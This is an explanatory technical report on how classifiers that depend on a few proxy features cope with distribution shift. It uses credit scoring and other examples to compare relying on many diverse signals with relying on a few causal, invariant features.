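# Robustness of classifiers that depend on a few proxy features under distribution shift

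## What it means for a classifier to depend on a few proxies

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or loan applicants into likely to repay or likely to default. It classifies each case using features, which are the recorded inputs that describe the case, and it learns how to do this from past cases with known outcomes. Many useful features do not influence the outcome but predict it because they are correlated with something that does. Such a feature is called a proxy. A proxy that works in one place or year can stop working in another. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, and a robust classifier keeps most of its accuracy despite such a shift.

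A lender might predict default from an applicant's postcode and phone type. Phone type is a proxy for income, which affects repayment. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) studied about 270,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that shipped goods before collecting payment. Among customers with a credit bureau score, 1.79% of orders from Android devices ended in default, against 1.07% of orders from Apple's iOS. Ten such features, including device, email provider, time of day and typing errors, predicted default slightly better than the bureau score did, as measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random payer (50% for guessing). The AUC was 69.6% for the ten features, 68.3% for the bureau score, and 73.6% for the two together.

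A feature can be called a proxy because it could stand in for something else, or because a model actually uses it that way. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) separates these two meanings. For example, postcode may track race closely in a segregated city, but a given credit model may still ignore postcode. Tschantz is concerned with proxies for attributes that a lender should not use, while in this report a proxy can stand in for anything that bears on the outcome, such as income or job security. The distinction still matters here, because a proxy that stops tracking what it stands for can hurt a model's accuracy only if the model uses it.

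A causal feature, unlike a proxy, influences the outcome. For example, a larger monthly instalment is harder to pay. Some features may be both proxies and causes. Customers who reached the furniture shop through paid advertisements defaulted more often than average, and Berg and colleagues suggest that repeated advertisements may tempt people into purchases they cannot afford. If so, the route to the shop is partly a cause of default as well as a sign of who is shopping. A spurious feature, or shortcut, is an input whose link to the outcome holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere. Proxies are the obvious candidates, though not all of them fail. Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, scored customers of a South American telecom company from their call records. For people with thin financial histories, the scores beat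 credit bureau models even in a different time period.

An environment, or domain, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one country, hospital or year. Lenders sometimes train a model on data from one environment and use it in another. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, describes a phone-based loan product in an East African country whose developers had no suitable training data and used data from another country in the region. A model family is a class of models trained in the same way, such as logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs turned into a probability), tree ensembles (many decision trees whose outputs are combined by voting or adding) or neural networks. Models from two families trained on the same columns can rely on different ones.

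### Few inputs by design, or few in effect

A classifier can depend on a few features because its designers gave it only a few. On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, introduced a score that uses 12 data attributes, whereas its old one used about 250 (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). The old scores are still in use. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?* reported that only about a quarter of the companies that used them had moved to the new one.

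The other kind of dependence is harder to see. A model may receive 250 columns and get nearly all its accuracy from three. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes average error on the training data, regardless of whether the model uses causes or proxies, or a few columns or many. The resulting model doesn't always rely on just a few. In a later draft of the furniture-shop study, Berg and colleagues split the predictive power among their ten variables and found that no single one dominated and almost all contributed. The number of columns a model receives therefore shows very little about how many it depends on, and one has to test the model to find out.

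The usual test is to shuffle. Take the trained model and some cases with known outcomes, and record the error. Then randomly reorder one column, so that each applicant receives some other applicant's phone type while everything else stays put, and run the same model again. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, trace the method to the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001. Averaged over cases, it amounts to

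importance of feature j = average of L(y, f(x with column j shuffled)) − average of L(y, f(x)),

where x is a case's inputs, f(x) the model's prediction, y the true outcome and L the penalty for a wrong prediction. A large value means the model was using the column. The alternative is to delete the column, train a new model and compare. That answers a slightly different question, because the new model can find another route to the same information. Deletion with retraining shows whether the data can spare the column; shuffling is aimed at the model a lender already has in use, which is the one that will break.

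Both tests are less reliable when inputs are correlated, and the shuffle test can overstate or understate a feature's importance. The scikit-learn example *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* trains a random forest (a tree ensemble) on breast cancer data. The forest is 97% accurate, and shuffling any one feature lowers accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. The features overlap so much that the forest gets the same information from the others when one is shuffled, so a small drop doesn't mean the feature is uninformative. Retraining with one feature from each correlated cluster again gave 97% accuracy.

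Hooker and Mentch show the opposite error. They simulated an outcome from ten features with known weights and made two of them strongly correlated. Random forests and neural networks then ranked those two above three others of exactly equal weight, and often above a feature with a larger weight. Linear models did not make the mistake. The cause is extrapolation: shuffling one of two linked columns produces combinations that never occur, and a flexible model's output there is close to arbitrary. Hooker and Mentch give the example of pregnant men. In the furniture shop, shuffling the operating system would produce desktop computers running Android. (Berg and colleagues merged device type and operating system into combined categories because the two overlapped so heavily.)

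The problem persists despite several attempts to fix it. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) find it in every non-trivial importance measure based on shuffling, including SHAP, a popular method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. One of their remedies shuffles only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict, which keeps the artificial cases close to real ones. But this measures only a feature's unique information, so if a model infers income from five overlapping proxies, all five could receive low scores. This is dangerous for robustness because one change in how income is reflected in people's habits could make all five proxies unreliable at once. Shuffling the overlapping columns together as a block is a better check, though someone has to decide which columns belong in the block.

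### How a proxy fails

To distinguish the kinds of failure, let X stand for the inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X) is how often each combination of inputs occurs, for instance the share of applicants with an iPhone. P(Y) is how often each outcome occurs, here the overall default rate. P(Y | X), read "P of Y given X", is how often each outcome occurs among cases with particular inputs, such as the default rate among iPhone owners. A classifier is essentially an estimate of P(Y | X).

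In the mildest case, the proxy's distribution changes but its relationship to the outcome stays the same. For example, the lender advertises in a richer city and the share of iPhone owners among applicants doubles, but they default at the same rate as before. This is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. The old estimates remain correct, although the model may predict poorly for combinations of features that were rare in training.

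*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls covariate shift the natural assumption where the inputs cause the outcome. For a proxy that reason is missing. Suppose that phone type matters only through income. Then

P(default | phone) = sum over income levels of P(default | income) × P(income | phone).

The default rate at each income level may be fairly stable from place to place, but the income mix of each phone's owners depends on who buys which phone. In an invented example, 10% of low earners and 2% of high earners default. If 80% of iPhone owners and 40% of Android owners are high earners, their default rates are 3.6% and 6.8%. If cheap second-hand iPhones then lower the share of high earners among iPhone owners to 50%, their default rate rises to 6%, though nobody's finances have changed, and owning an iPhone loses most of its value as a signal. If that share falls below 40%,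 the signal reverses. This weakening or reversal is concept shift, a change in P(Y | X) itself.

A proxy can also become noisier. For example, a new tracking script might misread one device in five, while the link between customers' actual phones and default stays the same. At the German default rates, and with equal numbers of each phone, customers recorded as iOS users would then default at about 1.21% and those recorded as Android users at about 1.65%. The difference would shrink from 0.72 to 0.43 percentage points. This is also concept shift, because the model's input is the recorded phone type. A model fitted to clean records will put too much weight on that input.

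Sometimes a feature a model depends on becomes unavailable. In February, Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, commented on a draft law that would ban address data from credit scoring without exception. A postcode model would then lose half its inputs. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) call a change in the set of available columns feature shift and distinguish it from distribution shift, in which the columns stay the same but their contents change. A model that expects a phone type still needs a value when that column is missing. Cheng and colleagues fill a missing numerical column with its training average and a missing categorical column with its most common value, so every applicant would appear to own the same phone. Values can also be missing for individual applicants. For example, some of the furniture shop's customers had settings that blocked the tracking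 of their device.

Finally, people may change the proxy on purpose. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded how they used their phones. Some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app's model guessed that they had a high income; others were rewarded if it guessed that they were intelligent. When participants could see the decision rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for a model built to account for how hard each behaviour is to fake. Outgoing calls and messages were easier to alter than incoming ones, and a person's average talk time was easier to alter than its variability.

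Björkegren and colleagues point out that gaming changes P(Y | X) as well as the distribution of X. A low earner who learns to use a phone like a high earner still has a low income, so that behaviour becomes a less reliable sign of high income. Gaming is therefore different from covariate shift, in which P(Y | X) stays the same.

Label shift, which fits none of these failures exactly, changes P(Y) but leaves P(X | Y), the mix of inputs among defaulters and among payers, fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines this as prior probability shift. For example, a recession could make default more common without changing the mix of phones in either group. By Bayes' rule, the odds of default would then rise by the same factor for every type of applicant. Android owners would remain riskier than iPhone owners by the same odds ratio, so the model would still rank applicants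 correctly, but its predicted probabilities would be too low and any approval threshold based on them would be wrong.

These clean cases are rare in real data. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, say that almost all real shifts mix changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y | X) in unknown proportions. They also use "label shift" for any change in P(Y), whatever else changes with it, a looser definition than the one above.

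### Measuring the damage

In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct predictions on new cases from the training environments. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the same share on cases from a different environment. The shift gap is out-of-distribution accuracy minus in-distribution accuracy, so it is negative when accuracy falls. Gardner and colleagues measured it for well-tuned tree ensembles on 15 tasks. The gap was −1.25 percentage points for predicting income in a different region and −22.58 points for predicting repayment of home equity loans at a different estimated level of risk. We cannot tell from the gap alone which kind of shift caused the loss.

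Average accuracy can also hide differences in error rates between groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the subgroup where it is lowest. A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in some error rate, such as the share of good borrowers whom the lender refuses. The invented numbers below are for two loan models applied to a new region with equal numbers of urban and rural applicants.

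| | Two-input model | Twenty-input model |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 80% | 88% |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy | 74% | 78% |
| Shift gap | −6 points | −10 points |
| Accuracy in the new region, urban / rural | 76% / 72% | 86% / 70% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 72% | 70% |
| Good borrowers refused, urban / rural | 12% / 15% | 6% / 20% |
| Fairness gap | 3 points | 14 points |

The twenty-input model loses more accuracy under the shift than the other model but is still more accurate afterwards. A lender that chose by shift gap would pick the other model, and so would a lender that cared most about rural applicants. Calling one model "more robust" therefore means little without naming the measure. Accuracy can also mislead when the outcome is rare. Roughly 1% of the furniture shop's customers defaulted, so a model that approved everybody would be about 99% accurate without identifying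 any defaulters, which is a good reason to report AUC there.

How a designer should handle fragile proxies is disputed. One position is to use many signals, so that when one stops predicting the label, the classifier can rely on the others. Another is to use a few well-chosen features, because every extra input is one more that can fail. A third is to keep or drop each proxy according to how it is likely to fail where the model will be used.

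## The case for many signals

A designer cannot know in advance which proxy will fail, so those who favour many signals conclude that a classifier should not depend heavily on any one proxy, however well it predicts in the training data. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) gives the example of a spam filter, for which the word "hurricane" may be an excellent sign of spam in one batch of emails and hardly appear in the next. It also describes a face recognition system whose camera loses a few pixels over time. Losing one pixel does serious damage if the classifier puts much of its weight on that pixel, but hardly matters if the weight is spread over hundreds.

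### One proxy against nine

Suppose that a lender has two models. Model A uses a single proxy that is right 90% of the time. Model B takes a majority vote of nine weaker proxies, each right 75% of the time. The nine are independent given the label: among applicants with the same true outcome, a mistake by one proxy does not make a mistake by another more likely. B is right whenever at least five of the nine are right, so

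accuracy of B = sum over k from 5 to 9 of C(9, k) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(9−k) = 95.1%,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k proxies out of nine. B starts ahead of A although every one of its inputs is worse than A's. It needs the independence even for this. If the mistakes fell on the same applicants, five at a time, the same nine proxies would vote with only 55% accuracy. (The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the general limit: a majority vote can do worse than its average member, but never has more than twice that member's error.)

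If one of B's nine proxies fails, this affects the result only when the other eight split four against four, which happens for 8.7% of applicants. For another 88.6%, at least five of the eight are right, so B is right whatever the ninth indicates. While the ninth proxy works, it gets three quarters of the tied cases right, which brings B's accuracy to 95.1%. If it does no better than chance, it gets half of them right, and if it reverses, so that it is right only 25% of the time, it gets a quarter.

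| What happens in the new environment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 95.1% |
| One proxy becomes a coin toss (A's only one) | 50% | 92.9% |
| One proxy reverses (A's only one) | 10% | 90.8% |
| All proxies reverse | 10% | 4.9% |

With one proxy reversed, B still beats A's best accuracy. B's accuracy would fall to 83.6% with two reversals and 58.1% with four. But when all nine proxies reverse, B does worse than A and much worse than any of its proxies, each of which is still right 25% of the time. Majority voting amplifies any tendency that most of its inputs share, including a tendency to be wrong.

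The protection therefore comes from independent failures, not from the number of proxies. Suppose each proxy has a one-in-ten chance of reversing in a new environment. If B's nine proxies reverse independently, its accuracy averages 90.1% across environments and falls below 50% in fewer than one in a thousand. If a single cause reverses all nine, its accuracy averages 86.1% and falls to 4.9% in one environment in ten. A's accuracy averages 82% and collapses just as often. The lender cannot tell from the training data which case applies to B, because the nine proxies look equally independent in both before the shift.

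### Training against deletion

Using nine proxies doesn't help if training puts nearly all the weight on one, and neural networks tend to rely on the simplest features that fit. Globerson and Roweis address this by changing what training minimizes. Their linear classifier multiplies each feature x_j by a weight w_j, adds up the results and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign. If y is the true label, feature j contributes y × w_j × x_j to the margin, which is how far the total lies on the correct side of zero. The support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier of this kind, incurs a penalty equal to the shortfall whenever the margin is below 1.

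Globerson and Roweis add an imaginary adversary who knows the weights and may set up to K features to zero, choosing separately for each example. The designer then picks the weights w that minimize

½‖w‖² + C × sum over examples i of max over deletions of [1 − y_i w · (x_i after deletion)]₊,

where [ ]₊ turns negative values into zero, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and C sets the balance between the two terms. This is a minimax problem, since the designer minimizes a loss that the adversary has maximized.

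The adversary's best move is to remove the K features that contribute most to the margin. Suppose K is 1 and the margin is 2. If one feature supplies the whole margin, deleting it leaves a margin of 0 and a penalty of 1. If four features supply 0.5 each, deleting one leaves a margin of 1.5 and no penalty. A margin M supplied equally by m features shrinks to M × (1 − K/m), so the best defence is to keep the features' contributions roughly equal. The ½‖w‖² term, which ordinary SVMs also have, encourages this too, but it does not depend on which features are decisive for a given example.

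Globerson and Roweis ran a synthetic test with 20 features, one much more informative than the rest, and deleted that feature from test cases with increasing probability. The ordinary SVM's error rose, while the minimax classifier's stayed roughly constant. They then trained both methods on pairs of handwritten digits that are hard to tell apart, with 50 images of each digit, and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images. The minimax classifier again lost less accuracy. On a public set of 4,601 emails, it beat the SVM even with no words deleted. On one author's collection of spam and legitimate mail, its advantage lasted up to about 20 deleted words, after which both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class. These comparisons somewhat favor the minimax approach, because the researchers tuned both methods on validation data with the same number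 of deletions as the test data, whereas a lender rarely knows in advance how many of its inputs will be missing.

Most real failures are also milder than deletions an adversary chooses separately for each example. A lender that loses access to phone type loses it for every applicant. Globerson and Roweis also formulated the problem with one set of deletions for all examples, but they could solve it only when there were few enough possible sets to check one by one.

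van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, drop the adversary. They train for the average result of random deletion, in which each feature has probability q of becoming zero. They do not need to generate damaged copies of the data, since for some penalties the average has an exact formula. Under squared error, with the surviving features scaled up by 1/(1 − q) to keep the average input unchanged, it is

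expected error = (w · x − y)² + q/(1 − q) × sum over j of w_j² x_j².

The second term spreads the weight across features. Suppose four features always have the value 1. A weight of 1 on one of them and a weight of ¼ on all four give the same prediction, but the sum of squared weights is 1 in the first case and ¼ in the second. Van der Maaten and colleagues add that every feature tends to get some weight, in case it is the one that survives.

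Van der Maaten and colleagues compared training for average deletion with Globerson and Roweis's worst-case method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using all 60,000 training images and ten digits. With half the pixels missing from the test images, training for average deletion improved performance by 40% for a classifier with quadratic loss, 47% with exponential loss and 60% with logistic loss, each measured against the same classifier without it. The logistic version beat the worst-case method at every level of deletion, while the quadratic and exponential versions beat it only when many pixels were missing. They conclude that it is better to prepare for the average case than for the worst.

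I would read that conclusion narrowly.

The test deleted pixels at random, which is what the average-case method trains for, and the two methods also used different loss functions. Someone such as a spammer might deliberately remove the most useful features, which is a different problem from random deletion.

The same idea works in large neural networks. Zhang and Bottou (2024), in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, took networks pre-trained on 1.2 million images and trained them further on smaller datasets while randomly masking about 90% of the features in the last internal layer. Each dataset had four parts in different styles, such as photographs and sketches, and they trained on three and tested on the fourth. Out-of-distribution accuracy for one type of network, averaged over four datasets, was 74.0%, compared with 72.0% for ERM and 72.9% for an ensemble, which combines the outputs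 of several models. The figures for a larger network were 71.4%, 70.5% and 70.5%. The gains are small, but Zhang and Bottou achieved them without any knowledge of the shift, since they chose their settings by in-distribution performance. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found similar evidence in language models, where ensembles of small models did better out of distribution than larger single models.

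### Why different shortcuts can cancel out

A spurious feature can do more harm than a deleted one, because it may point to the wrong answer. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that a classifier can still benefit from having more spurious features, provided they differ from one another.

Their illustration is a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In the training pictures, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses shape and fur. Given a brown dog on grass, the first model scores dog 0.4, cow 0.6 and camel 0 because of the grass. The second scores dog 0.4, cow 0 and camel 0.6 because of the fur. Both models are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4 for dog and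 0.3 each for cow and camel, which gives the correct answer. Averaging works here because shape supports dog in both models, while the two shortcuts support different wrong answers.

WiSE-FT averages the weights of two networks: CLIP, which learned from images and captions, and a copy of CLIP trained further on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. On five altered versions of ImageNet, CLIP scored 58.1% on average, the further-trained copy 53.8% and the averaged network 63.0%. Lin and colleagues found that the averaged network also correctly classified a substantial share of the images that both CLIP and the copy got wrong.

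Their theorem describes when this should happen, in a setting with three classes and two kinds of feature. Invariant features, such as shape, indicate the right class everywhere. Spurious features do so in training, but in a new environment each one breaks with probability p and then indicates a class at random. Suppose a model has two invariant features and three spurious ones. The spurious features outvote the invariant ones only if all three indicate the same wrong class. For each wrong class, this has probability (p/3)³, or 2.7% at p = 0.9. An ensemble of two such models with no features in common has four invariant and six spurious features, so at least five of the six must indicate the same wrong class. The probability of a wrong outvote falls to 0.5% for each wrong class. Ties add further errors in both cases. In simulations at p = 0.9, each model alone was 86.6% accurate and the ensemble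 97.4%.

For larger numbers, with n_v invariant and n_s spurious features, accuracy rises with

t = ((1 − p) × n_s + n_v) / √n_s.

Combining two equally large models that share no features doubles n_s and n_v, which multiplies t by √2. This result assumes unlimited training data, little noise, and equally strong, non-overlapping features. Its most important assumption is that each spurious feature breaks independently of the others.

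The formula also shows that extra shortcuts do not always help. If n_v stays fixed, adding spurious features lowers t until n_s reaches n_v/(1 − p). With five invariant features and p = 0.9, that point comes at 50 spurious features. Lin and colleagues report a related exception: when the second model has learned no invariant features at all, the ensemble can be worse than the better model alone. By the same formula, a model with only invariant features would be best of all. Their reply is that methods designed to find such features have performed poorly on real datasets, partly because they need data from many environments. (Whether causal features do better than all features on ordinary tables of data is a matter for experiment.)

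The models should also be about equally confident. On one altered version of ImageNet, the further-trained copy of CLIP was right 37% of the time but had an average confidence above 70%, so its mistakes dominated the average. When Lin and colleagues used training methods that limit overconfidence, the averaged network's score on the five versions rose from 63.0% to 64.9%.

In their most relevant experiment, Lin and colleagues compared signals that fail independently with signals that fail together. They put 32 coloured patches on each MNIST image. In training, the colour of every patch always matches the digit. In testing, each patch independently takes a random colour with probability p. A second dataset differs only in that all 32 patches are copies of one another, so they fail together. Lin and colleagues trained small networks from different random starting points and combined them.

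| Networks in the ensemble | Separate patches, p = 0.7 | Separate patches, p = 0.9 | Identical patches, p = 0.7 | Identical patches, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 26.7% | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 29.9% | 37.3% | 19.2% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 32.7% | 37.4% | 19.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 34.5% | 37.4% | 19.2% |

A single network does far better with separate patches than with identical ones, because it uses several patches. Each enlargement of the ensemble improves accuracy further, but only when the patches are separate. A classifier that used the colour and ignored the digit would score 1 − p + p/10, which is 37% at p = 0.7 and 19% at p = 0.9. The networks with identical patches scored almost exactly that, so they made practically no use of the digit. The table also shows that diversity has limits, since sixteen networks with 32 independent shortcuts still get about two thirds of the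 images wrong at p = 0.9.

### Features that share a source

One objection is that real proxies are often more like the identical patches. Device type, operating system and email provider may all reflect income and reach the lender through one tracking script. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) documents a case from a Boston hospital, where models predicted deaths in intensive care from 181 laboratory results and vital signs. In 2008 the hospital changed its record-keeping software, and the new system gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045, so the columns that the models relied on were empty. The AUC of a random forest fell by as much as 0.29, and most models did not recover quickly even when the researchers retrained them each year on all earlier records.

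Adding more features of the same kind does not solve this. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the error of a majority vote approaches the probability of a shared condition in which each voter is right less than half the time. For the lender whose proxies all reverse together in one environment out of ten, this limit is 10%. The paper also shows that n voters whose errors have correlation γ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters, measured by how sharply their combined vote concentrates, and never to more than 1/γ. Although the lender's γ across environments is only about 0.11, its nine proxies are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

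Voters that look different can still fail on the same cases. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of a program did not fail independently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. On the questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Weak members may account for some of the ensemble's shortfall, but voting can correct few errors when models agree on wrong answers this often.

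Lin and colleagues answer that worst-case theories are too pessimistic. These theories require a model to work in every possible environment, including one where all its shortcuts become misleading at once, so they cannot explain why averaging models works as well as it does on real benchmarks. This is a fair reply to the claim that many proxies never help, but it is weaker against the Boston case, where a routine software change caused the common failure.

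It is better to diversify over sources than over columns. Nestor and colleagues had clinical experts group the 181 raw measurements into 68 concepts, so that both codes for heart rate fed a single feature. The largest fall in AUC shrank from 0.29 to 0.06. The model still had many signals, but they no longer depended on one system's codes. The grouping required expert knowledge, since an automatic method that compressed the raw data to the same number of features did worse than using the raw data. Training against deletion could also account for shared sources. Training against Globerson and Roweis's adversary offers little protection if K is 5 and one software change removes 100 columns, but a designer who knows which columns share a source could delete them as a block during training.

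The risk that proxies fail together also does not justify relying on a single proxy. If the lender's one proxy depends on the same tracking script as the other nine, it fails along with them. A smaller model is safer only if the common cause does not affect its few inputs.

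## The case for a few well-chosen features

Those who favour using a few features give two reasons. The first is that the causes of an outcome should keep predicting it in places where proxies stop working. The second is that simple models get most of the available accuracy, and that the small extra gains of complex models tend to disappear when conditions change. These reasons can favour different models, since an outcome can have many causes and both features in a two-feature model can be proxies.

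### Why causes should keep working

A larger instalment is harder to pay in any region, whatever phones people there own. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) states the general principle that if a model includes all the direct causes of an outcome, the outcome's distribution given those causes stays the same under any outside change that does not act directly on the outcome.

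Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, turn this into a guarantee. Call a set of features S stable if P(Y | X_S), the distribution of the outcome given those features alone, is the same in every environment. Their predictor ignores all other features and predicts

f_S(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S],

the average outcome among training cases that match the new case x on the features in S. If Y is 1 for default and 0 for repayment, this is the default rate among matching borrowers. The theorem is that no model has a lower worst-case error than f_S, where

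worst-case error of f = sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(Y − f(X))²].

Here f is any continuous function of all the features, E_P is the average over cases from environment P, and 𝒫 contains every environment in which P(Y | X_S) is the same as in training. The sup (supremum) is in effect the largest value, so this is a minimax result.

To prove this, we can pair any environment in 𝒫 with a second one that has the same borrowers but random phone types. The second environment is also in 𝒫 because the stable features and the outcome are related exactly as before. Phone type carries no information there, so a rival model that also uses it cannot do better than f_S. Since f_S has the same error in both environments, the rival's error in the second is at least as large as f_S's error in the first. The argument also works if the error is the share of wrong decisions and f_S is the best classifier that uses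 only S.

Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020), in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, prove a related result that covers misclassification. They derive an upper limit on how much a model's error can grow between the training data and a new environment. In the worst case, this limit is never higher for models restricted to direct causes than for models that may use all features. This result is weaker because a model with a higher limit may still make fewer errors.

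Direct causes are the natural candidates for S, but they qualify only if the lender observes all of them and the mechanism that turns causes into outcomes is the same in the new environment. If some causes are unobserved, the default rate given the observed ones can change when the unobserved ones do. The mechanism itself can also change. A new bankruptcy law, for example, might make borrowers with the same income and instalment more willing to default. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the mechanism stays the same, and point out that nobody can test this on the training data, which do not include the new environment.

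The theorem also assumes that all other features can shift without limit. Its proof requires an environment in which those features are pure noise, but the causal structure may not allow such an environment. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that in such cases a smaller subset of the stable features may do better than the full set.

An example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) shows how much accuracy a model can lose when it is protected against unlimited shifts. A cause X₁ has variance 10. The outcome Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance 10, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ could be exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the illness and X₂ a blood test that reflects the severity. In this environment, the best linear model with both features predicts 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂, with a mean squared error of about 0.91. The best model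 with the cause alone predicts X₁, with a mean squared error of 10.

| Environment | Cause only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 10 | 0.9 |
| Noise in X₂ has variance 12 instead of 1 | 10 | 10 |
| X₂ has its usual spread but no link to Y | 10 | 35.6 |
| X₂ is stuck at 1,000,000 | 10 | about 826 billion |

The causal model has much lower error in the last two rows, and the theorem covers only cases like these. But its error in the training environment is eleven times as large, and the noise in the blood test has to become twelve times as strong before the causal model does as well. A doctor who expected the test to get only slightly worse would do better to use it. Tople and colleagues accept that predicting a disease from its symptoms may require features that the outcome causes. They add that such a model fails when something else changes the symptoms, such as a drug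 that lowers fever.

Using only stable features can also reduce average error. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues consider a proxy that equals γ × Y plus noise, where γ varies at random between environments. If γ averages zero, the proxy is as likely to be negatively correlated with Y as positively, and a model with only stable features has an average error no higher than that of a model trained on all features with the environments pooled. If γ has some other average, they can guarantee this only when γ varies enough. The second case seems closer to lending, where the advantage of iPhone owners may shrink or grow from place to place but is unlikely to reverse in half of them.

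### Finding the stable features

A lender rarely knows the causes, so it needs a way to find them. One way is invariant causal prediction, a method from Peters and colleagues that uses data from several environments. Suppose the lender has records from three regions and three features: instalment, income and phone type. For each of the eight subsets of these features, including the empty one, the method fits one model to all the data and computes the errors (actual minus predicted outcomes). It then tests whether the errors look the same in every region, for example whether they have the same mean.

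Phone type alone fails the test if iPhone owners default more often in one region than in another. Instalment alone fails if incomes differ between regions. Instalment and income together pass, and so do all three features if phone type adds no information once income is known. The method then keeps only the features that appear in every subset that passed, which here are instalment and income.

Taking the intersection protects against false causes. The true set of direct causes S* is stable, so if each test wrongly rejects a stable subset with probability at most α, S* passes with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it passes, the intersection cannot contain anything outside it. Writing Ŝ for the method's answer,

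P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

With α at 5%, the method returns a false cause at most one time in twenty, but it may well miss true ones. If the subset of instalment and income passes, and the subset of instalment and bank balance passes too, the method keeps only instalment, the feature they share. With data from a single environment, there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset passes and the method returns no causes. The search also becomes impossible with many features, because each one doubles the number of subsets. The 250 attributes in SCHUFA's old score would produce more than 10⁷⁵ subsets.

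Invariant causal prediction is so cautious that it is good for discovering causes but poor for prediction. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues run a similar test on each subset of features, then choose the passing subset with the lowest error on validation data. When all environments are alike, their method selects every feature, whereas invariant causal prediction selects none. However, their method can drop a proxy only if the proxy's relationship with the outcome already changed between training environments. In simulations, it usually kept non-causal features whose distribution had not shifted between those environments. A lender whose three training regions all had the same phone market would keep phone type as a feature and discover that it was unreliable only in the fourth region.

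A test of the method used the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 samples that each lacked one known gene. The task was to predict a target gene's activity from up to ten other genes when one of those genes had been deleted. In 39 cases the deleted gene was a cause of the target's activity, and ordinary regression on all the predictor genes did well. In 269 cases the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause, and the regression made more severe errors than the method did. The method gave reasonable predictions in both groups.

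Deleting a gene is an extreme shift, though, much closer to the theorem's worst case than to a change in who buys which phone. In the 269 non-causal cases, even predicting the target's average without using any features worked comparatively well. On a dataset about schools, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues found that their method performed about as well as ordinary regression on the pooled data, perhaps because the environments differed too little.

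### Learning stable features from raw data

These methods choose among existing columns, so they are little use for photographs, where no single pixel identifies a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let the model construct its own features. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for a representation Φ, a function that turns raw inputs into features, such that one classifier on top of Φ is the best possible in every training environment at once. In their hypothetical example, cows stand in green pastures in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from another. Because the link between green and cow varies, a model that relies on the background cannot be optimal in both countries, but one that relies on the animal's shape can.

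The practical version minimizes

sum over environments e of [ R^e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R^e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ].

R^e is the average error in environment e, Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and the number w multiplies every prediction. If the slope of R^e with respect to w is not zero, scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in that environment. The parameter λ sets the weight of the penalty on this slope, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

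IRM also relaxes the test of stability used in invariant causal prediction. In the toxin example, Arjovsky and colleagues let the noise in the outcome differ between environments, so the causal model's errors have a different spread in each one. Invariant causal prediction therefore rejects even the true cause. IRM accepts it because the best prediction from X₁ is X₁ in every environment. IRM also needs only one round of training instead of a test for every subset of features, although the optimization is difficult.

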